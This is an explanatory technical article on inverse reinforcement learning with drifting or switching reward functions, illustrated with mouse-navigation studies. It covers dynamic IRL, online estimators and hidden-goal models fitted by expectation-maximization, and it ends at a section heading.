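# Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying or Switching Reward Functions

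## Inferring goals from behaviour, and why one fixed reward can fail

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent may be a taxi driver, a robot or a mouse. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, or to each state and action, measuring how much the agent wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem for machine learning. Economists had by then studied a closely related problem for a decade, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the two fields converged on similar mathematics. The largest published application they know of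 estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips.

Most IRL methods assume that the agent wants the same thing throughout a recording. A smaller group of methods lets the reward change within one recording. Much of this work concerns mice, because a mouse wants water less after it has drunk its fill.

### A grid, a mouse and a noisy planner

Both kinds of method describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) uses a 5-by-5 grid as a test case. The states are the 25 cells, and the actions are up, down, left, right and stay. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in cell $s$ leads to cell $s'$. If every move succeeds, each probability is one or zero. The reward function $r(s)$ might be high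 at a water cell at the bottom and a home cell in the upper left corner, and zero elsewhere. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, and a policy is the probability of each action in each state. A perfect planner would take the best action every time. That makes a poor model of an animal, because a single wrong turn would then rule out the true reward. The usual choice is a Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are likelier but never certain:

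$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. Double both values and the figure rises to 88%. The size of the rewards therefore also measures how consistently the agent acts, and Ashwood and colleagues need no separate setting for noise. (Other authors divide $Q$ by a constant, the temperature, which does the same job.)

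The long-run values come from a pair of equations that refer to each other:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Soft value iteration solves them by starting with $V$ at zero everywhere, computing $Q$ from $V$ and a new $V$ from $Q$, and repeating until the values converge. Each round spreads the water's effect on value one cell further, until value increases towards the water from every cell. The method is called "soft" because the second equation uses a soft maximum over actions, where ordinary value iteration uses the maximum. For values of 2 and 1, the maximum is 2 and the soft maximum is 2.31.

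That extra 0.31 can be interpreted in two ways. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the equations for an agent that receives a bonus for randomising, on top of its reward. The economists' agent instead always takes the action it likes best, but its preferences depend partly on passing tastes that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that if those tastes follow a particular bell-like distribution, the formulas are the same. The choice probabilities are then identical, so an observer cannot tell the two agents apart from their behaviour, however much of it they see.

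### Many rewards, one behaviour

An IRL method takes the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as known, along with a set of trajectories, and looks for $r$. The trouble is that the answer is not unique. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave the field its first methods in 2000, called this degeneracy. Their standard case is the reward that is zero everywhere. If nothing matters, every action is as good as every other, so any behaviour at all counts as optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out their general condition. Label the agent's chosen action in every state $a_1$, and let $U(s)$ be the total discounted reward it collects from state $s$ onwards by keeping to those choices. A reward makes the choices optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and every other action $a$,

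$$\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a_1)\,U(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s')$$

This condition means that no other action leads, on average, to better states. The zero reward satisfies it, since $U$ is then zero everywhere. So does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies it, and the sum of any two such rewards. Ng and Russell chose among these rewards with a rule of thumb that favours the largest gap between the best action and the second-best, and penalises large rewards.

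A Boltzmann policy disposes of the zero reward, since an agent with nothing to gain would choose at random and real agents mostly do not. It leaves plenty of others. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the whole set. Writing $\lambda$ for the temperature, the rewards that produce a given policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

$$R_f(s,a)=f(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a \mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,f(s')$$

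where $f$ is any function of the state whatever. On the 25-cell grid that means 25 numbers which an analyst may set at will. The reason is easy to follow as bookkeeping. The first term pays the agent $f(s)$ for being where it is, and the last charges it, in advance and at a discount, for the payment it will collect in the next cell. Along any route the payments and charges cancel, all but the first payment, and the agent cannot change where it started. So $f$ has no effect on what the agent does, and behaviour carries no trace of it.

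More data from the same setting cannot resolve this ambiguity, but data from a second setting can. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Analysts more often narrow the set of possible rewards by assumption. Ashwood and colleagues, like many before them, assume that the reward depends only on the state, which excludes most choices of $f$ because they would make the reward depend on the action too. Real recordings are also finite, which adds a second kind of ambiguity. Gleave and Toyer point out that two rewards may be the same everywhere the agent went but differ in places it never visited.

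### The usual method, and where it breaks

The standard way to fit a single fixed reward is maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Many distributions over paths would reproduce the agent's average number of visits to each kind of place. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For example, a mouse on the grid might spend an average of 12 of its 50 steps at the water. The algorithm starts with a reward of zero everywhere, so the model mouse wanders at random and spends about 2 steps in each cell. The water cell is 10 visits short, so the algorithm raises its reward by a small multiple of 10, and it lowers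 the reward of cells that the model visits too often. It then recomputes the policy by soft value iteration, counts the expected visits again, and repeats until the model's average visits match the mouse's. Gleave and Toyer show that each correction is also a gradient ascent step on the likelihood of the recorded actions, so the method amounts to maximum likelihood estimation. They also describe the later "causal" version, which handles chance outcomes properly, whereas the 2008 approximation can treat a lucky outcome as something the agent chose.

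The method worked well when Ziebart and colleagues applied it to 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features for things like road type and turns. The model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest roads. But they gave the model the destination of every trip. One set of road preferences could therefore serve for all trips, because the reward didn't have to account for the changing destinations.

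A mouse's goal has to be inferred from its behaviour. In the simulated grid of Ashwood and colleagues, water is more rewarding than home for roughly the first 25 of 50 steps, and home is more rewarding afterwards. No fixed reward on cells reproduces a mouse that leaves home, drinks and goes back. If home is more rewarding, the mouse has no reason to leave, and if water is rewarding enough to justify the trip, it has no reason to return. Noise aside, a fixed reward gives each cell one best direction, but this mouse needs one direction on the way out and another on the way back.

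Suppose the mouse crosses a corridor cell 100 times on its way to water and 100 times on its way home. A fixed policy has only one set of probabilities for that cell, so its best fit gives each direction a probability of one half, even though the mouse always goes one way in the first phase and the other way in the second. A second night of recording would not change this estimate. In a Boltzmann policy, larger rewards mean more consistent choices, so the fit also tends to shrink the rewards to match the mixed directions, and a mouse with a clear purpose at every moment looks careless. The fitted map shows both goals, since the mouse spends time at both, but not the order in which the mouse pursued them.

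One solution is to include thirst in the state. The reward function could then stay fixed, favouring water when thirsty and home when not. But cameras do not record thirst, and an analyst would have to know in advance to include it.

Ashwood and colleagues compared fixed and time-varying rewards using recordings of thirsty mice in a 127-node labyrinth with a water port at one dead end. They fitted models to 160 trajectories and scored them on held-out trajectories. Two fixed-reward methods, standard maximum entropy IRL and a version with a neural network, gave the held-out trajectories a far lower probability than the team's own method, dynamic IRL, in which the reward varies over time. Dynamic IRL's advantage would presumably be smaller on a more varied sample, because its reward depends on time and the team had first selected trajectories that resembled one another and so followed a similar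 timetable.

### From one reward per trajectory to several

The founding papers of inverse reinforcement learning left open what to do when behaviour is strongly inconsistent with optimality, and whether one could then find "locally consistent" reward functions for specific regions of the state space. The latter question allowed that an agent might follow different rewards in different regions, with no single reward covering them all.

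The first answers divided up the recordings instead. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, start from a driver who heads carefully to the store one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Nobody has labelled the trips. Their method assumes a small number of intentions, each with its own reward weights $\theta_j$ and its own overall share $\rho_j$ of the trajectories, and fits them by expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden labels and updating the model. The guessing step gives trajectory $i$ a probability of belonging to intention $j$:

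$$z_{ij}\;\propto\;\rho_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)$$

The product runs over every step of the trajectory $\xi_i$, so an intention scores well if its policy would probably have produced the whole trajectory. The updating step then runs ordinary IRL once per intention, with each trajectory weighted by $z_{ij}$.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles, using 12 trajectories from two simulated experts, one who walked round the puddles and one who ignored them. They allowed for five clusters, and the fit returned two distinct policies and three duplicates. It divided the probability between clusters for paths that either expert might have taken. In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, two of which involved hitting all the other cars on the road. The method then had to infer one driver's reward from a short sample, using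 the earlier driving as background. Clustering the earlier data first did clearly better than pooling it all under a single reward, which again averages different goals, this time between trajectories.

Clustering does not help with the mouse, however, because each of its trajectories contains both the trip to the water and the trip home. A method that gives every trajectory one reward would put them all in one cluster and average over the two trips as before. Cutting the recordings at the moment the mouse turns for home would solve this, but that moment is hard to identify.

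*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets an agent's reward function change partway through a trajectory. Its example is a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and changes route halfway when an electronic toll comes into force. At each step the agent follows one of several reward functions, and it may switch to another as it moves. The probability of switching can depend on where the agent is. Clustering whole trajectories is the special case in which the agent never switches.

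If the reward can change within a trajectory, the model has to restrict how it changes. Giving each of 25 cells a separate reward at each of 50 steps takes 1,250 numbers, and a fit with that much freedom could explain any move by making the next cell attractive at just that step. The reward also becomes more ambiguous. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the free function $f$ becomes a different free function at every time step.

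A model can limit how the reward changes in two main ways. A drifting reward may change only a little from one step to the next, which suits thirst and fatigue because both build up slowly compared with a single move. A switching reward jumps among a small set of fixed reward functions, or goals, and stays constant between jumps, which suits the driver and the toll. Halfway through its trip, the mouse may want water and home about equally under a drifting reward, whereas under a switching reward it wants one of them and only the observer is unsure which.

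## Fitting a reward that drifts gradually

Dynamic IRL (DIRL), which Ashwood and colleagues developed for mice in a labyrinth, limits how the reward can drift. It builds the reward at every step from the same few maps of the environment and penalizes large changes in each map's weight between steps.

### Fixed maps, moving weights

A goal map gives every state a fixed number. A water map might hold 1 at the water port and 0 elsewhere, and a home map might hold 1 at the home cage. The reward at step $t$ is a weighted sum of $K$ such maps:

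$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Here $u_k(s)$ is the value of map $k$ at state $s$, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is its weight at step $t$. If the water map starts with weight 3 and the home map with weight 1, the port is the better place. Once the weights have moved to 1 and 3, the mouse has a reason to go back home. The maps never change, so fitting a mouse that became interested in a new place halfway through would require an extra map.

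Representing the reward as $K$ fixed maps with time-varying weights cuts the number of unknowns from $|S|\times T$ to $(|S|+T)K$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $T$ the number of steps. For the 127-node labyrinth and 20-step trajectories, a separate reward for every node at every step would require 2,540 numbers. Two maps require 254 values and 40 weights, for a total of 294. However, the rewards of different states cannot all change independently. If each map gives two dead ends equal values, their rewards stay equal at every step.

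The second restriction is a prior on the weights, meaning an assumption about which weight curves are plausible before seeing any data. Each weight equals the previous one plus a small random change:

$$\alpha_{k,t}=\alpha_{k,t-1}+\epsilon_{k,t},\qquad \epsilon_{k,t}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Each weight follows a Gaussian random walk, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change at each step. In the grid simulation of Ashwood and colleagues, $\sigma$ is $2^{-3.5}$, or about 0.09. The changes partly cancel, so over 50 steps a weight typically moves by about 0.6.

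Under this prior, a change of size $d$ in a single step lowers the log probability by $d^2/2\sigma^2$. At the simulation's $\sigma$, a sudden jump of 1 lowers it by 64, while the same change spread evenly over 25 steps lowers it by about 2.6. The fitted reward will therefore change gradually unless a jump fits the recorded actions much better. With 160 trajectories, the jump needs to raise the log-likelihood by only about 0.4 per trajectory, so a large dataset can outweigh the prior.

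Given the reward $r_t$ at step $t$, soft value iteration produces a Boltzmann policy for that step, as it does for a fixed reward. The calculation uses $r_t$ for all future steps, so the modeled mouse plans as if its reward will never change, then replans at the next step with the new reward. A real mouse that headed home early because it expected to get tired would violate this assumption.

### Fitting maps and weights in turn

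Neither the maps nor the weights are known at the start. DIRL gives both random values and then alternates, improving the maps while it holds the weights still and the weights while it holds the maps still. For the maps, it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log\pi_t(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\;-\;\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2$$

The double sum is the log-likelihood of every recorded action in all $N$ trajectories. The last term penalises large map values, with a strength set by $\lambda$, and keeps them near zero where the actions give no reason for anything else. For the weights, it maximises the same log-likelihood minus the cost of moving:

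$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log\pi_t(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\;-\;\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\alpha_{k,1}^2+\sum_{t=2}^{T}(\alpha_{k,t}-\alpha_{k,t-1})^2\Big]$$

(Ashwood and colleagues write the penalty in matrix form and add a term that depends only on $\sigma$, which doesn't affect this update.) Both updates use gradient ascent, which works because the soft maximum is smooth, so a small change in a map value or weight produces a small, computable change in the probability of each action. After each update the algorithm recomputes the rewards and policies, and it repeats until the values stop changing. Because the maps and weights multiply each other, gradient ascent can stop at a fit that is only locally best, and different random starts may lead to different fits.

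Four settings remain to be chosen: the number of maps $K$, the discount factor $\gamma$, the map penalty $\lambda$ and the drift size $\sigma$, which all maps share. Ashwood and colleagues tried a broad range of values for each and kept those with the highest held-out log-likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes trajectories left out of the fit. Choosing $K$ raises further problems, discussed later. They report a running time of 20 minutes on a laptop for about 4,000 decisions in the labyrinth.

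### A test with known answers

The team knew the true reward in the 5-by-5 grid because they simulated the data themselves. They made a home map and a water map, drew the weights from the random walk, and generated 200 trajectories of 50 steps each. They fitted DIRL to 80% of the trajectories and scored it on the rest. Models with two and three maps predicted the held-out trajectories equally well, so the team examined the two-map fit, which they could compare with the truth. Its maps, weight curves and rewards over time were all close to the true ones. A simulation in a 127-node labyrinth also worked.

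Different parameters can produce identical behaviour, so Ashwood and colleagues adjusted the fitted parameters to remove this ambiguity before making that comparison. Adding the same constant to every state's reward at a given step doesn't affect behaviour, since the mouse collects it wherever it goes. Doubling a map and halving its weights doesn't either, so the height of a weight curve means little until the analyst has fixed the scale of its map.

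With two maps there is a further freedom, which follows from simple algebra:

$$\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2=\tfrac12(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)(u_1+u_2)+\tfrac12(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)(u_1-u_2)$$

A "water plus home" map and a "water minus home" map, with suitable weights, give exactly the same reward at every step as separate water and home maps. Because all maps share one $\sigma$, the right scaling also makes the penalties equal, so both pairs score the same on the fitting objective. The combined reward $r_t(s)$ is therefore more reliable than any single map, and a map's name depends partly on how the analyst separates the mixture.

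The simulated mice also satisfied every assumption of the model. They used Boltzmann policies, their weights followed the random walk, and all 200 trajectories ran on the same timetable. The test shows that the fitting procedure works under those conditions, but not how much its estimates worsen when one of them fails. The team computed the 95% intervals for the weights from the curvature of the weight objective with the maps held fixed, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the maps.

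### What DIRL needs from a recording

The weights in the equations above are indexed by step but not by trajectory. All trajectories therefore share one set of weight curves, and step 12 has to be the same stage of the trip in each of them. Suppose every mouse turns for home abruptly, but at different steps between 5 and 15. The shared curve would show the pull of home growing gradually over those ten steps, although no single mouse changed gradually.

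Real trips rarely line up so well, so Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick out similar ones, measuring similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another. This left 200 trajectories from the ten thirsty mice. Each mouse had made over a hundred trips, so the fit covers less than a fifth of their trips that night. The selection also dropped roughly the first 25 trips of each animal, which suited the team because they did not want to model learning. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, object that DIRL depends on stereotyped sequences of identical length, and that selecting data to meet this requirement could distort the natural statistics of the behaviour. The objection seems fair for any claim about mice in general, though it has less force for a claim about one well-practised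 trip.

DIRL also needs over a hundred trajectories, because a single decision often doesn't reveal an animal's current goal. For instance, the way to the water and the way home may begin with the same turn. Pooling many trajectories at the same time step helps because the animals are then in different places, and in some of those places different goals lead to different moves.

Finally, each map learns a separate reward for every state, and what it learns about one state tells it nothing about the next. That is manageable with 127 nodes. It is hopeless for a body posture described by eight coordinates, since ten bins per coordinate would already give 100 million states. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that a neural network could first compress the states into a few features, and leave that to future work. (*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023)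 departs from DIRL on another point, replacing smooth change with discrete jumps between goals.)

### Following a reward as the data arrive

Someone with a single long recording of one agent cannot use DIRL, because there is nothing to align. An online estimator is designed for that situation. It holds a current guess at the reward and corrects it after every observation. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, give a simple version. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the reward after $t$ observations. The estimator predicts how likely each action is, observes the action $a_t$, and shifts the parameters so as to make that action more probable:

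$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$\eta$ is the step size. The estimator can then discard the observation, so its memory use stays constant however long the recording is. Li and Burdick had in mind a household robot whose owner's preferences may change over the years. In one of their benchmarks, though, the observer must infer the location of a parking lot's exit from the movements of the cars, and the exit doesn't move. This tests how well the estimate converges to a fixed reward, rather than how well it tracks a changing one.

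Whether an online estimator can follow a change depends largely on its step size. Suppose an observer estimates a slowly drifting number from noisy readings, and the step size is the fraction of the way the estimate moves towards each new reading. If the step size shrinks as $1/n$, the estimate is the plain average of all readings so far. After 1,000 readings, the next one has a weight of about a thousandth, so the estimate hardly responds to change. If the step size stays at 0.1, the influence of an old reading halves about every seven steps, and the estimate follows a steady drift about nine steps behind. However, the estimate keeps fluctuating by about 23% of the noise in a single reading, even when the true number is constant. A larger step size shortens the lag but increases the fluctuation. The drift size $\sigma$ in DIRL involves a similar trade-off, but DIRL uses the whole recording,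 so it can use later steps to correct its estimate of the reward at earlier ones.

Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, prove what a constant-step estimator converges to when the observed agents are still learning. An example is a radar that keeps adjusting its settings to perform better. Let $\theta$ be the settings and $R(\theta)$ their expected reward. Each learner in a series starts at a random point and takes small, noisy uphill steps on $R$. The observer sees the settings change, and the difference between two successive settings gives a noisy reading of the slope of $R$ at that point. The observer cannot choose where these readings are taken.

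Their estimator moves a point $z$ around the space of settings:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k+\mu\Big[\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\kappa_k\,g_k+\nabla p(z_k)\Big]p(z_k)+\sqrt{\mu}\,p(z_k)\,w_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the slope just observed, and $\kappa_k$ is a weight that falls towards zero as the learner gets further from $z_k$, so distant readings have little effect. The density $p$ describes where learners start, and the terms containing it correct for regions where they start unusually often. The step size $\mu$ is constant, $\beta$ is the ratio of the learners' step size to $\mu$, and $w_k$ is fresh random noise. The slope pushes $z$ uphill while the noise keeps it from staying at the top, a combination known as Langevin dynamics. In the long run, the time $z$ spends near any setting is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. With $\beta=1$, a setting whose reward is higher by 2 gets about 7.4 times as many visits. The observer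 can therefore recover $R$, up to an unknown scale and an added constant, by taking the logarithm of the visit counts.

The first theorem of Krishnamurthy and Yin makes this precise for a fixed reward. As $\mu$ shrinks towards zero, and under conditions on the noise and the smoothness of $R$, the whole path of $z$ converges in distribution to a continuous random motion with those long-run proportions. Their second theorem lets the reward jump among a finite set of functions at random times unknown to the estimator. The outcome depends on how often the jumps come:

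- When jumps are much rarer than one per $1/\mu$ steps, the estimator behaves as it would for a fixed reward.
- When jumps are much more frequent than that, it follows the average of the reward functions, each weighted by its share of the time. A fixed-reward fit to the mouse fails through the same kind of averaging.
- When the two rates are comparable, $z$ follows a random motion whose uphill direction switches whenever the reward does.

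Only the last case counts as tracking, and its guarantee is limited. Reading off the reward requires $z$ to explore, and the theorem does not guarantee enough time for that before the next jump. The theorem also does not cover smooth drift. One could approximate drift by many small jumps, but Krishnamurthy and Yin do not work that case out. With many parameters, a learner is almost never close to $z$, so nearly every slope reading is wasted. For an example with 124 parameters, they needed a second version of the algorithm, which averages over a pool of slope readings at each step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) restates both theorems, lists the rate of convergence as a question for future work, and refers to a separate analysis of how the algorithm behaves with finite data.

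For animal recordings, the theory is useful mainly as a guide to step sizes. The algorithm needs the gradients that a learner follows, but a mouse's path through a maze shows only its choices. The algorithm also recovers $R$, the payoff of a whole policy, whereas a goal map gives the value of a place.

### Motifs for continuous movement

Wang and colleagues start from the problem of having too many states. Their method, Motif-based Continuous Dynamics discovery (MCD), describes each pair of state and action by a short list of features, $\phi(s,a)$, which they call motifs. It learns the motifs from what happens next, by factoring the transition probabilities:

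$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}m(s')$$

Stepping right into a cell and stepping left into the same cell have the same outcome, so they can share the same features. Suppose the reward is also a weighted sum of the motifs, $r_t(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}w_t$. Putting both expressions into the equation for long-run value gives

$$Q_t(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}b_t,\qquad b_t=w_t+\gamma\sum_{s'}m(s')\,V_t(s')$$

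Long-run value is then a weighted sum of the same motifs, and the policy weights $b_t$ combine the immediate reward with the value the agent expects afterward. This saves a great deal of computation because MCD, once it has learned the motifs, can adjust $b_t$ directly until the Boltzmann policy matches the recorded actions, without running soft value iteration inside the loop. It then gets the reward weights $w_t$ by computing $V_t$ from the fitted values and subtracting the second term.

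Wang and colleagues checked this on a 3-by-3 grid with nine tasks, each of which rewarded moves towards a different cell. The recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. MCD needed at least nine motifs for this, one per cell, and with fewer the reward maps blurred. However, MCD was given each trajectory's task label, so the experiment did not test whether it could detect when a reward changed.

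Continuous movement requires a different fitting procedure because summing over all possible actions is infeasible. MCD learns its motifs by training a network to distinguish the actual next state from randomly drawn states, and it fits the policy by a similar comparison between actions. It places a Gaussian random walk on $b_t$, much as DIRL does on its weights. But recovering $w_t$ requires $V_t$, which Wang and colleagues can compute only in discrete settings, so in continuous settings MCD produces time-varying policy weights but does not recover a reward.

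Each recording gets its own weight curves, so the recordings don't have to be aligned, but there is much less data for fitting each set of curves. For freely moving mice, Wang and colleagues track eight points on the body in two dimensions and use 64 motifs, so a 250-frame clip supplies 4,000 velocity readings for 16,000 weights. The fitted curves therefore depend heavily on the penalties for abrupt change and for using many motifs at once. When the team varied the smoothness penalty, their accuracy score fell only slightly, even when the penalty was very strong. The score thus seems fairly insensitive to this penalty, but quite different curves might earn similar scores.

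A lunar lander simulation shows why policy weights need to be distinguished from rewards. MCD fitted a separate set of weights to each moment in recordings of a trained agent landing a rocket. In the clip Wang and colleagues describe, two motifs share the weight while the craft falls fast and tilts left, and one motif dominates once it brakes. Yet the reward function stayed the same throughout, favouring a smooth, upright touchdown. With exact motifs, one constant set of policy weights would have described the agent from start to finish. The shift in the fitted weights marks a new phase of the manoeuvre rather than a change of goal.

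## Fitting a reward that switches among a few goals

A switching-reward model has a few fixed reward functions, or goals, that all trajectories share, and exactly one of them drives the agent at each step. Each trajectory follows its own unobserved sequence of goals, so the model doesn't need DIRL's assumption that rewards change on the same schedule in every trajectory.

### The hidden-goal model

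Let $K$ be the number of goals and $z_t$ the goal at step $t$. Goal $k$ has a reward function $r_k$, and planning with $r_k$ gives a Boltzmann policy $\pi_k$. A trajectory starts under goal $k$ with probability $\rho_k$. After each step the agent moves from goal $i$ to goal $j$ with probability $\Lambda_{ij}$, and these numbers make up the goal transition model. The probability of a trajectory's actions together with one particular sequence of goals is

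$$\rho_{z_1}\,\pi_{z_1}(a_1\mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The formula leaves out the chances of moving between states because they are the same under every goal, so they don't help identify which goal was active. Statisticians call this structure a hidden Markov model.

The diagonal entries $\Lambda_{kk}$ control how long goals last. A goal that persists with probability 0.9 at each step lasts ten steps on average, and one that persists with probability 0.95 lasts twenty. The probability that the agent drops a goal does not depend on how long it has held that goal. As in DIRL, the agent plans as if its current reward will not change.

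### Estimating the goal at each step

As in the work of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, EM alternates between estimating hidden labels and updating the model. Here, each label belongs to a single step instead of a whole trajectory, and the model includes transition probabilities as well as rewards.

Estimating the goals means considering every possible sequence of them, and with two goals and 500 steps there are more than $10^{150}$. The forward-backward algorithm gets the exact answer in two passes through the trajectory. The forward pass computes $F_t(j)$, the joint probability of the actions up to step $t$ and of goal $j$ being active at that step:

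$$F_1(j)=\rho_j\,\pi_j(a_1\mid s_1),\qquad F_t(j)=\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_i F_{t-1}(i)\,\Lambda_{ij}$$

Each step needs only the totals from the step before, because the next goal depends on the past only through the present goal. The backward pass begins at the end with $B_T(i)=1$. It computes $B_t(i)$, the probability of all later actions if goal $i$ is active at step $t$:

$$B_t(i)=\sum_j\Lambda_{ij}\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,B_{t+1}(j)$$

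Multiplying the two gives the probability of each goal in the light of the whole trajectory:

$$w_t(k)=\frac{F_t(k)\,B_t(k)}{\sum_j F_t(j)\,B_t(j)}$$

Suppose a mouse is in a long corridor with water at the right end and home at the left. At each step, it goes right with probability 0.8 if its goal is water (W) and 0.2 if its goal is home (H). The goal stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and the mouse starts with either goal with probability 0.5. It goes right, right, left, left, left.

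| Step | Action | Probability of W from past and present actions | Probability of W with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 2 | right | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 3 | left | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 4 | left | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 5 | left | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The middle column of probabilities comes from the forward pass alone. After the first action, W has probability 0.80. The mouse may then switch, so before the second action the probability of W falls to $0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.20=0.74$. A move to the right is four times as likely under W as under H, so seeing one raises the probability of W to 0.92.

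Taking later actions into account changes the third probability of W the most, from 0.56 to 0.20. Before the third action, the predicted probability of W is 0.84. The mouse then moves left, which is four times as likely under H, so the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1 in favour of W. This move could be a slip on the way to the water or the first step home, and only later actions can distinguish the two. The next two moves are also to the left. They are about five times as likely if the mouse was already heading home at step 3, so the odds become 4 to 1 against W.

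At step 2 the later actions count even more heavily against W, by about 6 to 1, but the odds in favour of W had been above 11 to 1, so W remains more likely. At step 4 the probability of W was already low, so it could not fall as far. The last value cannot change, since no actions follow it.

### Updating the rewards and the transitions

With the goal probabilities in hand, EM updates each reward separately. For goal $k$ it looks for the reward that maximises

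$$\sum_{\text{trajectories}}\sum_t w_t(k)\,\log\pi_{r_k}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This is ordinary IRL with a weight on each step. In the corridor, the two moves to the right count as 0.74 and 0.64 of an action for W, and as 0.26 and 0.36 for H. A policy that matched these weighted counts would pick "right" with probability 0.78 under W and 0.19 under H, close to the starting values.

The new transition probability from goal $i$ to goal $j$ is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of steps at which $i$ was active and another step followed:

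$$\Lambda_{ij}^{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_{t<T}P(z_t=i,\,z_{t+1}=j\mid\text{all actions})}{\sum_{t<T}w_t(i)}$$

The two passes also give the numerator, since each term is proportional to $F_t(i)\,\Lambda_{ij}\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,B_{t+1}(j)$. In the corridor, the expected number of switches from W to H is 0.70, and the expected number of steps under W, excluding the last step, is 1.68. The new switching probability is therefore $0.70/1.68 \approx 0.42$, and the persistence of W drops from 0.9 to 0.58 after one update. Five actions are too few to estimate persistence, so in practice one sums the counts over all trajectories before dividing. The starting probability $\rho_k$ becomes the average of $w_1(k)$ over trajectories.

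Each round of EM raises the likelihood of the recorded actions or leaves it unchanged, as long as the reward update doesn't worsen its own objective. Like DIRL's fitting procedure, EM can still stop at a fit that is only locally optimal. For instance, if two goals start out identical, each step fits both equally well, so the updates never separate them. Analysts therefore run EM from several random starts. Nguyen and colleagues used 15 for each experiment and kept the fit with the best value of EM's objective.

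Fits from different starting points can also number the goals differently, so that goal 1 for one animal is goal 2 for another. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, the paper that introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), first fits all the animals together, then starts each animal's fit from the pooled one, which tends to keep the numbering the same.

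Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, worry that fits that are only locally best make later neuroscience hard to reproduce. They return to a convex formulation by Ng and Russell, in which any locally best solution is also best overall. On a 16-by-16 grid, their solver took 1.65 seconds, and the recovered reward led to the correct action in 94% of cells. They also adapted the method to an agent with successive subgoals, a "snake" chasing a reward that jumps to a random cell each time it is collected. In that test, they gave the solver the times at which the reward moved. The solver could therefore be run after a method that finds the switches, but it cannot replace that method.

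### The likeliest sequence of goals

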